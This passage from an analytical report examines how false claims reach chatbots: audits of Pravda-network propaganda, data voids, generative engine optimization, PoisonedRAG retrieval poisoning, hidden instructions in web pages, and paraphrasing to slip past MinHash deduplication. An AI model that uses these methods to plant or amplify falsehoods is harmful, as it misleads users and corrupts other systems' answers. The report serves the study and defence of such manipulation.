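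A more recent test that also involved NewsGuard had a more reassuring result. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions in English about false claims from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Some questions were leading, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and all of them identified the premise of the monastery question as false.

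NPR also compared six chatbots with four search engines to see what people would have found without a chatbot (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the claim at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page gave false information, so one accurate link was enough to pass. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines.

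The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links beneath them. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims for which they appeared. Google replied that such queries are rare and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links. The rarity objection applies to every audit here, but a comparison with search engines partly addresses it, because both systems get the same rare questions.

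| Audit | Questions | Systems and languages | Search | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 claims, three prompts each | Ten chatbots; published prompts in English | Eight chatbots cited sources | Answers repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, eight times each | Four chatbots; English | Chatbot decided | Answers confirming the claim; links to Pravda | 5%; 8% |
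| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five topics, three questions each | Four chatbots; five languages | Chatbots cited web sources | Citations of Russian state-linked sources | 18% |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 50 claims from one foundation | Five models; three languages | Models cited web sources | Answers supporting the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR, August 2026 | 30 questions | Six chatbots; English | On | Answers debunking the claim | About 75% |

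### Three possible origins of one false answer

A chatbot may give the same answer, that a foreign navy owns the port, for any of three reasons. It may have learned the claim in training, found it through a search, or had no information about the port and agreed with a leading question.

A claim's date can rule out training as the reason a chatbot repeats it. One of the Manchester and Bern questions came from a Pravda article of 17 March 2025, five weeks before the test. That was far too late for ChatGPT-4o to have learned the claim in training, and the newest claims that NPR used were also far too recent. A chatbot that repeats a claim this recent must have found it through search or accepted it from the question. Audits that use the newest claims therefore provide very little evidence about whether chatbots learn planted claims in training.

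When a chatbot repeats a claim from an older article, it may have retrieved the claim online or learned it in training. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) attributes the Demos results to retrieval, and the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links. flyingpenguin objects that the team never checked whether the models had already learned the claims in training. The links are good evidence that the models found the material online, but they don't show that a model would have answered differently without it.

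Miller reports that 98% of the foundation's pages the team audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and presents this as evidence that the foundation had prepared them for machines. According to flyingpenguin, a standard plugin for the publishing software WordPress adds this setting by default. The setting also appears in the code of Abu-Fadel's article about the NPR test, so it is weak evidence of a plan.

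Even when a chatbot clearly found a false claim through search, its citations don't show which publisher caused it to repeat the claim. In its August 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim rested on a fake report that imitated a Romanian news channel and used AI-generated audio, according to Mediafax's *Cele mai populare 10 chatbot-uri cu inteligență artificială furnizează utilizatorilor informații false*. Six of the chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and several cited Pravda sites.

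Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation, had also spread the story. If the Pravda sites had not copied it, a search might have returned another copy. Copilot made such a substitution when it stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites directly and began to use the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. The problem is worse for claims from RT or TASS, which the Pravda network copies in bulk and many other sites also carry.

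### An audit that could tell them apart

A better audit would start with claims that only the network has published. The network copies almost everything it publishes, so a model that repeats a claim correctly may have learned it from the original article. Researchers would have to look for errors the network introduced, such as a name or a number that its translation software got wrong. If a model repeats such an error with search switched off and without seeing it in the question, it very probably learned the error from the network's text.

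The researchers would also need two sets of similar claims for comparison. One set would come from state media articles that the network never copied. The other would consist of unpublished falsehoods that the researchers invented, to measure how often a model simply agrees with the claim in a question. They would test each set with search off and on, using the same prompts. The figures below are made up to show how to read the results.

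| Claims | Failures with search off | Failures with search on |
|---|---|---|
| Invented for the test | 10% | 10% |
| Published by state media but not by the network | 15% | 22% |
| Published only by the network | 12% | 26% |

In this example, 10 points of every figure come from agreement alone. Training on the network's pages adds 2 points (12 − 10), and finding them through search adds another 14 (26 − 12). State media adds 5 points through training and 7 through search. An ordinary audit would report only the 26%, and its readers might attribute all of it to grooming.

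For claims that both the network and state media have published, researchers could repeat the test with the network's domains removed from the search results. If the false answers persisted and cited RT instead, the network would have made no difference. Researchers could also run a second check on training by comparing models whose training data end before a claim appeared with models whose data end after it, although newer models differ from older ones in other ways too.

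Switching search off completely is easiest with an open model or a developer's version of a commercial one. Testing only those models would invite the objection OpenAI made to Demos, so the researchers should put the same questions to the public chatbots as well. People who don't know which set a claim belongs to should score the answers. The researchers should also publish separate counts for answers that repeat a claim, repeat it with a warning, decline to answer or debunk it, so that readers can apply their own rule.

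Audits also need to vary the wording of their prompts. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, a student project at the University of Michigan, does this by prompting chatbots with headlines from Pravda sites, either in the original words or reworded, and by phrasing the questions either sceptically or not. If a chatbot repeats a claim only when the prompt uses the original words, few users are likely to come across it by chance.

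Such an audit would have to be much larger than most of those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates p and q at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

7.84 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

independent claims in each set. For the difference between 12% and 26% in the example, that is about 120 claims. For the difference between 10% and 12%, it is about 3,800. An effect of 2 points is similar in size to what Graf and colleagues found in their largest model after tuning, and Demos, with the most claims of the audits in the table, used 50. The Michigan project, which includes 10,000 automated prompts, comes closer to the scale needed to detect an effect of training.

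## Data voids: questions with few good pages

Chatbots did worst in the audits that asked about subjects the press had hardly covered. Search engines had the same weakness long before chatbots did. In 2018, Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, gave the name "data void" to a question or search term for which few trustworthy pages exist.

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather and property sites generate for every town in the country. Someone with an agenda could easily have put a new site among them. The first page matters most because fewer than 3% of Bing searches led to the second.

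### Five kinds of void

In the 2019 edition, Golebiewski and boyd distinguished five kinds.

| Kind | How the gap opens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for a name before reporters have published much about it | "Sutherland Springs", a Texas town, just after a mass shooting in 2017 |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin or take over a phrase and prepare pages for it | "crisis actors", used of the survivors of school shootings |
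| Outdated terms | Writers drop a term that people still search for | "social justice", which hostile writers came to define |
| Fragmented concepts | Different camps use different words for one subject, so their searches lead to different pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" |
| Problematic queries | Few serious writers address a loaded question in its own words | "did the Holocaust happen?" |

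A breaking-news void closes once newspapers cover the story, but other kinds can stay open for years. *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) traced the history of the phrase "crisis actors", which originally meant people who play victims in emergency drills. Conspiracy theorists applied it to real victims after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012 and kept creating pages about it. In 2018 CNN interviewed a survivor of another shooting so that he could deny being a crisis actor. Viewers searched for the phrase and found the conspiracy theorists' pages.

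### What search passes to the model

Search engines were built to return something. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), danah boyd recalls that when she and Golebiewski began their work, no search engine told users that there was too little information. Ranking doesn't solve the shortage, because it only sorts the pages that exist, and the best of five bad pages still comes first. Someone looking at a results page might notice that every site is unfamiliar, but a chatbot's fluent summary of those results hides that.

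Suppose a chatbot reads the top ten pages for each search, and a campaigner has published four pages claiming that the port was secretly sold. A user asks who owns the port, a question that 2,000 honest pages also cover. If the search engine picked ten matching pages at random, only about one search in fifty would return a planted page. Search engines actually rank pages, so a planted page has to outrank at least 1,991 honest ones to reach the top ten.

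Another user asks whether the government secretly sold the port to a foreign navy. Only five pages mention a sale: the four planted ones and a blog post by a local journalist who found no record of it. The chatbot can read up to ten pages, so it reads all five. Even if the search engine ranks the journalist's post first, four of the five pages the model reads about the sale are false. The table shows how many honest pages it would take to change this, assuming the engine ranks every honest page above every planted one.

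| Honest pages on the sale | Planted pages that the model reads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 |
| 6 | 4 of 10 |
| 8 | 2 of 10 |
| 10 or more | 0 of 10 |

Even good ranking excludes no pages unless more than ten match the query, because there are ten places to fill. A real search engine would probably fill any empty places with general pages about the port, and a careful model might detect that those pages name a different owner.

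### One page can be enough

In 2004 a company challenged search specialists to reach the top of Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had not appeared anywhere on the web. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes how the specialists filled the web with the phrase but lost to Anil Dash, a blogger who wrote one post and asked his readers to link to it. His post still ranked first fifteen years later.

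Thomas Germain's hot-dog article worked in a similar void. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's search data for the topic showed a flat line. Germain also wrote about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When his Scientific American interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary praised Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, one of the officers Germain had made up.

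*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a larger scale. The researchers invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page about each. Twenty-five days later they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted content, or at least a link to it, appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, and whether it appeared depended mostly on the site that hosted the page.

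| Site that carried the page | Answers | Planted material appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Domain more than six years old, with inbound links | 180 | 56% |
| New site that the team submitted to Google | 189 | 29% |
| New site left for crawlers to find | 135 | 0% |

The zero probably means that search engines had not found those pages, so it is weak evidence about whether chatbots would have relied on them. Breaking news was the most effective kind of void and problematic queries the least, with the odds of success about twelve times higher for breaking news. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may make the systems more cautious.

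The 31% overstates how often a user would be misled, because it includes answers that carried a warning and a few that only listed the link. Without those, 109 answers, or 22%, gave the planted content with no warning. A sceptical tone helped a little. The share of answers in which the planted content appeared fell only from 31% to 28%, which could be chance, but 41% of the sceptical answers that used the content carried a warning, compared with 16% of the neutral ones.

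The experiment has no matching set of well-covered subjects, so it can't show how much of the success was due to the data void. The closest comparison is one claim the team attached to a heavily reported story, the Epstein files. That claim appeared in one of nine answers.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. By June, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*). Much of that manipulation is commercial, and a common form is a list of the best products in which the publisher ranks its own first. Lily Ray, the search specialist who had tipped off Germain, found that Google's AI summaries cited such lists 38% less, and that 83% of the AI answers that did cite one left out the company that had ranked itself first (Rijo, 2026, *Google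 AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*).

This suggests Google can act against a format it recognises, but an article about red aircraft or a news story about a port has no such format.

### Gaps or grooming

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the Pravda network because of gaps in reliable coverage, not manipulation. They reason that if flooding the web had groomed the models, Pravda links should appear in answers to all sorts of questions. Instead, all 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Of these links, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from the team's own. If the links had been spread evenly across all the answers, about eight would have appeared in answers to the three general questions, but none did.

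That difference is real, but it mainly applies to Copilot, which gave most of the answers with Pravda links. UTS researcher Alena Radina describes a similar experience in a comment. She asked ChatGPT and Copilot about Russia's motives in Ukraine and got mainstream sources, with no Pravda links even when she requested Russian sources. Both chatbots also rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and referred her to fact-checkers. But those claims had been in the news for months by then, so the data voids around them had presumably been filled.

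The prediction is the weak point. A model that had learned a general slant in training might well show it on every kind of question, but flooding that works through search should succeed only where honest pages are few, as in the port example. The clustering of Pravda links in data voids is therefore what one would expect whether the network had no influence beyond filling gaps or was manipulating chatbots through search as well as anyone can.

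A data void doesn't produce a falsehood by itself. Before publishing anything, Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT about their invented subjects and kept those for which it searched the web and reported little or nothing. The exception was fragmented concepts, where it was supposed to find the original idea. The systems began to repeat the claims only after the researchers published one page on each subject. A chatbot can still invent an answer or agree with a leading question, but Alyukov and colleagues saw no made-up web addresses, and several chatbots supported the same falsehoods, which makes independent invention unlikely.

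A campaigner can also create a void instead of looking for one, by inventing a story, because no honest writer will have covered an event that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target or create voids, but they doubt that the Pravda network does. It copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the same subject, and they would expect a network targeting voids to concentrate on obscure topics.

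This is a fair point about intent, but it matters less for the effect. A network that publishes everything will fill many data voids without targeting them. If only one in a hundred of its roughly 3.6 million articles a year covered something nobody else did, that would be 36,000 articles. That proportion is a guess, but copying is so easy that the network would gain little by choosing its subjects more carefully.

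On this evidence, the two explanations describe parts of the same process. Planted pages can succeed where good pages are scarce, and users then find whatever the campaign has put there. Alyukov and colleagues have good support for a narrower claim, that nothing in their data suggests the network can outweigh existing good coverage through volume.

They also argue that users will rarely meet such answers, because someone has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards have to fail. This holds for people who think of their own questions, but a campaigner can supply the question, for instance by praising an unknown supplement in a parents' forum and urging readers to look it up. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million different queries from social media posts that told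 others what to search for. When Guerra and colleagues worked two phrases from each planted page into the neutral questions, the success rate rose from 31% to 39%.

### Small languages and local politics

In a passage that Nieman Lab quotes, Golebiewski and boyd expected data voids to be a greater problem outside English, where there is less text. Hardly anyone has tested this. Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, and Robertson's queries were mostly English. ISD found little difference between French, German, Spanish and Italian, but all four languages have many newspapers. The best reason to expect a greater problem outside English is that state media supply up to 18% of the pages in some training corpora for smaller languages.

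A chatbot could also search in English and translate what it finds. That would help with a question in Welsh about the war in Ukraine, which thousands of English pages cover, but much less with one about a Welsh town council, which the English web may not cover either. Local politics raises many such questions in every language, such as who paid for a candidate's house or why the council closed a school. The Social Design Agency planned to insert invented crimes by a leading politician into an Armenian encyclopedia. The language was small but the subject was national, and a mayor would have been an easier target. A local void can still matter even though it misleads fewer people than a national one, because a few dozen votes can decide a council seat.

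### Filling the void, declining or warning

Removing bad pages doesn't close a void because, as Golebiewski and boyd point out, new ones can easily take their place unless someone publishes something better. Newspapers sometimes do this in time. When a rumour spread in February 2020 that Democrats had rigged the Iowa caucuses, EC and colleagues found that articles addressing it were published during the surge in searches, and some slightly before. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, smaller outlets quickly corrected the false claim that left-wing activists were responsible, but the Washington Post and FactCheck.org did so only hours or days after the searches had died down. A newsroom can publish a first report within about 20 minutes, but it needs longer to confirm a suspect's name, and a fabricator publishes without waiting for confirmation.

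Corrections can also spread the claim, as the CNN interview did. This risk may be smaller with chatbots, because a newspaper could publish a plain correction without promoting it, and few people would see it except those who asked about the claim. Cost is the greater obstacle, since a false page costs less than two cents, while a reporter may need a day to establish that there was no sale. Broad pages written in advance are better value. If the port authority keeps a current public record of who owns each dock, a chatbot can use it to answer any rumour about a sale, as long as it also searches for the dock's owner and not only for the rumour.

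A chatbot could decline to answer when it finds few pages. But when companies added search to their chatbots, refusals disappeared from NewsGuard's audits. Declining would hurt honest users, because most obscure questions have nothing to do with propaganda, and the only page about a village bus service may well be right. The chatbot would do better to report what the page claims and say that it found no other source.

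Google has a poor record of warning users about data voids. Robertson and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries three times between October 2023 and September 2024. About 1% produced a warning banner, nearly always because nothing matched the search well. The banner about unreliable results appeared for 301 queries in the first round and for none in the last, although the results had barely improved. Using a model trained to recognise unreliable results, the team found 29 to 58 times as many low-quality voids as Google had marked. The banner was also erratic while it existed. On average, about 3% of the queries that had it lost it within hours.

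The chatbots that Guerra and colleagues tested wrote their own warnings for about a quarter of the planted content. But each claim appeared on only one page, which makes it easy to notice that no other source confirms it. Four pages on four domains would look like confirmation. If a warning depends on the number of sources, one person could avoid it by publishing several pages (a Sybil attack), unless the chatbot can tell that the same person wrote them all.

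## Experiments on search-connected systems and generative engine optimization

Researchers began testing ways to get a page into AI answers more than a year before the American Sunlight Project described LLM grooming. They wanted to help shops and small publishers, but their results also apply to propaganda, because a search-connected chatbot processes a propagandist's page the same way as a shop's.

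### Where the 40% figure comes from

The name generative engine optimization (GEO) comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 10,000 questions, ranging from real Google searches to Oxford essay topics, and saved the text of the top five Google results for each. GPT-3.5 answered the 1,000 test questions using these pages and cited them. For each question, the researchers then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and compared GPT-3.5's answers before and after the rewrite.

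They measured how much of the answer rested on the page, giving more weight to sentences near the top. A page's score is

Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/n), summed over the sentences s that cite it,

where |s| is the number of words in the sentence, pos(s) is its place in the answer and n is the number of sentences. If an answer has ten sentences of equal length, the first counts about two and a half times as much as the last. The team scaled the scores so that the five pages' shares add up to 100%.

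| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Quotations added | 27.2% |
| Statistics added | 25.2% |
| Smoother writing | 24.7% |
| References added | 24.6% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Search terms repeated | 17.7% |

Adding quotations raised the page's share by 7.9 points, or 41% of its starting value. The page was already one of the five that the model had to read, but Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, notes that people often present this gain as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The team that ran the experiment also tested Perplexity, a commercial search chatbot, and found gains of up to 37%. According to Martinez, they uploaded the pages to Perplexity as files, so again no search engine had to find them.

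The method did not require the additions to be true. In one example, the rewriting model added a claim that robot use had risen by 70% to an article about automation, and the article's visibility went up by 65.5%. If invented numbers work as well as real ones, dishonest publishers have an advantage, because finding a real number takes longer than making one up.

### Being found and being cited

Martinez breaks the probability that a chatbot cites a page into three factors:

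P(cited) = P(chatbot searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval).

Aggarwal and colleagues measured only what happens after retrieval. In an audit that Martinez cites, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. Suppose that the port page turns up in 10% of searches and that the model cites it in half of those cases. The probability of a citation is then 0.422 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 2.1%. Rewriting the page to make a citation after retrieval 41% more likely raises this to 3.0%. If the rewriting also reduces the page's chance of turning up from 10% to 7%, the probability falls back to 2.1%.

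Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *SAGEO Arena* that rewriting a page can make it harder to find. They built a system that searched 171,003 web pages by matching words, reranked the results with a second model, and used GPT-5 mini to write the answers. On average, rewriting a page's main text reduced its chance of reaching the top 20 search results from 58% to 53%, and its chance of being cited from 50% to 47%. Some rewrites replaced common words with ones people are unlikely to search for, such as "alimentary routines" for "eating". When the system searched by meaning instead of matching words, the relative drop at the search stage was about 2% instead of 9%.

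Rewriting only the titles, summaries and headings raised the chance of reaching the top 20 to 71%, but the citation rate only to 52%. Much of the benefit disappeared at the reranking stage, where pages did worse after every kind of rewriting. Part of that loss came from how Kim and colleagues selected the pages. All of them were in the reranker's top ten before rewriting, so even a random change could only lower the share that ranked there.

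In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) kept the set of retrieved pages fixed and measured how much earlier the model cited a page after it was rewritten. They used more than 1,900 questions in six areas, including news, debates and shopping. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and area gave a significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, all in product recommendation, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

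The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more than how they were rewritten. Moving a retail product's page to the top of the list led GPT-4o mini to cite it 2.77 places earlier on average, while the best rewriting method moved the citation up by 0.36 places. For general web questions, the figures were 0.87 and 0.10.

Puerto and colleagues say their results disagree with the earlier ones because the two studies used different measures. This is plausible, since a page can fill more of an answer without being cited any earlier. But they also read the earlier position-weighted scores as a decline, when those scores clearly rose. The two teams also used different models, which may explain some of the difference.

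In the two areas where rewriting had helped, the average gain also shrank as more of the competing pages used the same method. Whenever one page moves up a fixed list, another moves down, so the average gain must be zero once everyone has rewritten their pages. This is a serious problem for someone selling headphones, but much less so for someone spreading the port story, because in a data void there may be no competing page.

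Newer methods adapt to the chatbot or to rival pages. *AgenticGEO* (2026) describes an automated optimizer that scored 25.5 on one model, compared with 23.7 for the best earlier method and about 20.7 for repeating search terms. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) describes a method that reads competing pages before choosing its edits. However, the competitors were simulated, and the rewritten pages were less faithful to the originals than those produced by earlier methods. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most GEO research still keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed.

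### Live pages on current chatbots

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published their rewritten pages on a real website. They invented 80 brands and gave each one six products with identical specifications. One product had a plain, template-generated description, and each of the others had text from a different GEO method. The team gave ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok the links to all six pages and asked each system to rank the products.

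CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text using a model's rankings as feedback, usually won. The table shows how often each chatbot ranked the CORE product first when all prices were equal. Chance would give 17%.

| Order of the links | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.5% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| CORE last | 73.8% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| CORE first | 93.8% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

ChatGPT's results look like an ordinary effect of position. Gemini's are harder to explain, because CORE did far worse in both fixed orders than in random order, even when its link came first. Something other than CORE's position probably changed between the runs. The team repeated a test under unchanged conditions only on ChatGPT, so how much the other two systems vary between runs is unknown.

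CORE's success is also close to a best case for the optimizer, because in the last phase of writing the team gave CORE the rankings that ChatGPT had produced for products that weren't yet winning. A method tuned to one model can fail badly on another. When the researchers gave the same texts directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, again with equal prices, Claude never ranked the CORE product first and on average ranked it last or nearly last.

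Adding statistics worked less well. Products described this way came first in only 7.5% of ChatGPT's rankings when the products were presented in random order. A checking program flagged all 80 of these descriptions for numbers that the specifications did not support, but ChatGPT still ranked them above the accurate, plain descriptions, with an average place of 3.1 out of 6 compared with 5.9.

The team supplied the links, so the experiment did not test whether a chatbot would find the pages. The experiment by Guerra and colleagues is still better evidence on that question because its chatbots had to find the planted pages themselves.

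### Planting texts in a search collection

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues tested whether planted text can make a system give a specific wrong answer. They added five texts for each target question to collections of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. They had to know the question in advance and be able to add texts to the collection, but one version of the attack required no access to the inner workings of the search software or the language model.

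The size of the collection gave little protection because the system read only five texts per question, and all five could be planted. When it read more, it also took in genuine texts, and the attack worked less often. This resembles the port example, in which four planted pages supplied most of what the chatbot read about the sale. But a text in such a collection is chosen only for how well it matches the question, whereas a new website must also compete with sites that have links and a reputation.

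Later researchers attacked commercial systems. Martinez reports that Pfrommer and colleagues moved products up by about three places in a Perplexity model's answers, and Nestaas and colleagues raised the rate at which chatbots recommended an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. Both teams put instructions to the model in the pages. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions on a web page, but that training would not help against a false statement about a port, which has the same form as a true one.

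Martinez reports that GRADA, which reranks retrieved documents based on their relationships with each other, reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with little loss of accuracy. It would presumably work less well against a campaign that supplies most of the documents on a subject, since the campaign's pages would support one another.

It is less clear whether newer models resist planted text better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked the heavily optimized CORE descriptions last, which looks like resistance, while GPT-6 ranked them first. Neither result shows how the models would treat a plainly written falsehood.

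### When retrieved pages disagree

A Sybil attack works best on a system that counts sources. A chatbot that retrieves several conflicting pages might count them, but it might also follow the page that best fits the question, the one it reads first, or the one from the most reputable source.

As Martinez recounts, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models conflicting evidence on a question and altered the texts to see what changed the answer. The models strongly favoured text that addressed the question directly, often more than text with features people associate with credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. This preference would presumably benefit a page whose title repeats the user's question, as many of the Hanover Institute's do.

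Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, compared more of these influences in 252,000 trials. They gave six models pairs of product reviews that differed in one respect, and recorded which review the model cited first. They ran each pair in both orders to separate the effect of content from that of position. Odds of 3 in the table mean that the model cited the expected review first three times as often as the other.

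| Difference between the two reviews | Odds for the expected one, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| On the subject or off it | 221 to over 10,000 |
| Listed first or second | 1,795 to over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026 or 2019 | 14 to over 10,000 |
| Claims with or without evidence | 2.1 to over 10,000 |
| Consistent or self-contradictory | 1.7 to 4.1 |
| Information organized or scattered | 1.1 to 3.9 |

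The statistical method can't estimate very large odds precisely, so the largest values show only that the model nearly always chose one of the two. The smaller values are more worrying, because at odds of 1.7 a model still cited the self-contradictory review first more than a third of the time. Relevance and a recent date had much larger effects, and a campaigner can supply both with almost no effort.

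These trials measured citations, but a model can list a page as its first citation in order to reject it. They also can't show whether a source's reputation matters, because the researchers replaced the names of publishers and brands with invented ones. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) sets out a test of part of that question, pairing about 110,000 true and false claims with real or fabricated references, partly to see whether a fake reference can make a model deny something true.

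None of these experiments varied the number of pages making a claim while keeping everything else the same. *PoisonedRAG* comes closest, since its attack weakened as honest texts made up more of the retrieved set. But planting more pages can help an attacker even if the model never counts them. Suppose a chatbot reads five pages about the sale of the port in random order and believes the first. One planted page among the five would decide 20% of the answers, and four would decide 80%. An outside auditor might well conclude from these results that the chatbot was weighing claims by the number of pages that made them.

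Researchers could separate the two effects by always putting an honest page first and increasing the number of planted pages after it from one to four. They could then compare four pages from one site with the same four pages from different sites. If the model's answers supported the claim more often when the sites differed, false identities would have an effect beyond that of the number of pages. If not, a campaigner would need separate sites only to get more pages into the search results.

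### The GEO trade

Publishers have a commercial reason to want chatbots to mention them. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that people who get their answers from a chatbot may stop visiting the websites those answers draw on, which would deprive the sites of advertising revenue and donations. A mention in the answer may then be the only attention a publisher gets.

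Vishwakarma and colleagues, who work for the software company Sprinklr, describe a typical service. The software checks whether a chatbot recommends the client first. If it doesn't, the software looks for the client's pages among the sources the chatbot cited and scores them against a checklist. The company advises clients to state the price, keep dates current, support claims with evidence and compare the product with its rivals. If the chatbot never cites the client, the company recommends ordinary search engine optimization. Most of this advice would also improve a page for human readers.

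There is little evidence that such services bring in customers. In one study that Martinez discusses, a website's visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after its owner optimized some pages, but visits to the untouched pages rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. The researchers estimated that the optimization multiplied visits by 1.82, but a placebo test at other dates gave a p-value of 0.16, so the increase could be due to chance. A client may also mistake random variation for success. In another study, when the same question was repeated within a day, only about 34% to 42% of all the sources listed in either run appeared in both.

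Martinez proposes four conditions that separate optimization from manipulation. The rewritten page must stay factually accurate, and readers must be able to verify its statistics, reviews and references. The page must not contain hidden commands to the model. Its publisher must disclose any commercial interest and treat competitors fairly.

A clinic that adds its prices and opening hours meets all of these conditions, but a shop that writes its own customer reviews does not. Research on GEO sometimes treats reviews as more text to improve. In the experiment by Kong and colleagues, all five methods rewrote the reviews as well as the descriptions, and the program that checked for unsupported numbers did not examine the reviews. This was harmless with invented products, but on a real shop's website it would be fraud. A company that ranks its own product first in a list of the best products deceives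 readers if it presents the list as an independent test, even if nothing in the list is false.

Networks of sites are a harder case because these conditions apply to one page at a time. Clock Tower X's websites disclose their sponsor, but even if every article on them were accurate, a chatbot could still treat one client's view as agreement among several sources. Better rules would also require an owner to make its sites recognizable as one source to both software and people.

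Firms may have a commercial incentive to build such networks. Martinez cites an industry-supported study in which AI search engines drew heavily on what third parties wrote about a company, and suggests that GEO may depend more on a network of sources than on any single page. A firm can seek this coverage honestly by sending its product to reviewers, but inventing the reviewers costs less and guarantees a good review.

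Aggarwal and colleagues defend GEO as a way for small publishers to compete with large ones. When they added references to all five pages at once, the page Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility, while the top page lost 30%. They argue that search engines favour sites with many inbound links, which small businesses struggle to get, whereas a language model's answer can depend on a page's text instead. Clear writing can also help users, since a chatbot is more likely to report a clinic's opening hours correctly if the page states them plainly.

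Rewriting can lift a low-ranked page whether or not the page deserved its rank. Inbound links are hard to get for both a village bakery and someone who has just registered a site to publish the port story. If chatbots gave links less weight, both would benefit, but the campaigner could produce new pages much faster. A filter against promotional writing would not solve this problem because, as Martinez warns, it could also penalize small publishers who describe their products honestly.

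## How well filtering training data works

Developers filter web text mainly to save computing time and get a better model. The filters also remove some planted pages. But most filters test how well a page is written or how closely it matches other pages, and a campaigner can control both.

### A copied article and a paraphrase

The usual test for near-copies, MinHash, compares runs of words. Suppose the port story is 400 words long, so that it contains 396 runs of five words. If another site publishes a version of the same length and the two share S runs, their similarity is

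J = S/(792 − S),

or the number of shared runs divided by the number of different runs in both texts together. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long. The software therefore reduces each document to 112 numbers, calculated so that any one of them matches between two documents with probability J. It splits the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as near-copies if they agree on a whole group. The probability of that is

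1 − (1 − J^8)^14.

These settings come from *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the multilingual corpus that Li and colleagues searched for state media. The table shows the results of applying them to four versions of the story.

| Second site's version | Shared runs | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 396 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Four words changed, far apart | 376 | 0.90 | Over 99.9% |
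| Every tenth word changed | 200 | 0.34 | 0.2% |
| Paraphrase that keeps a few stock phrases | 20 | 0.03 | Practically zero |

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) says MinHash catches "lightly paraphrased" text. In this example, it catches a copy with one word in a hundred changed, but not a copy with one in ten changed. A language model can reword the whole story for less than two cents.

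Other settings don't help much. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a looser first step that uses runs of three words. This step would flag the version with every tenth word changed in about three of four cases. But the software then calculates the exact similarity and ignores pairs below 0.8, so this version would still pass the filter.

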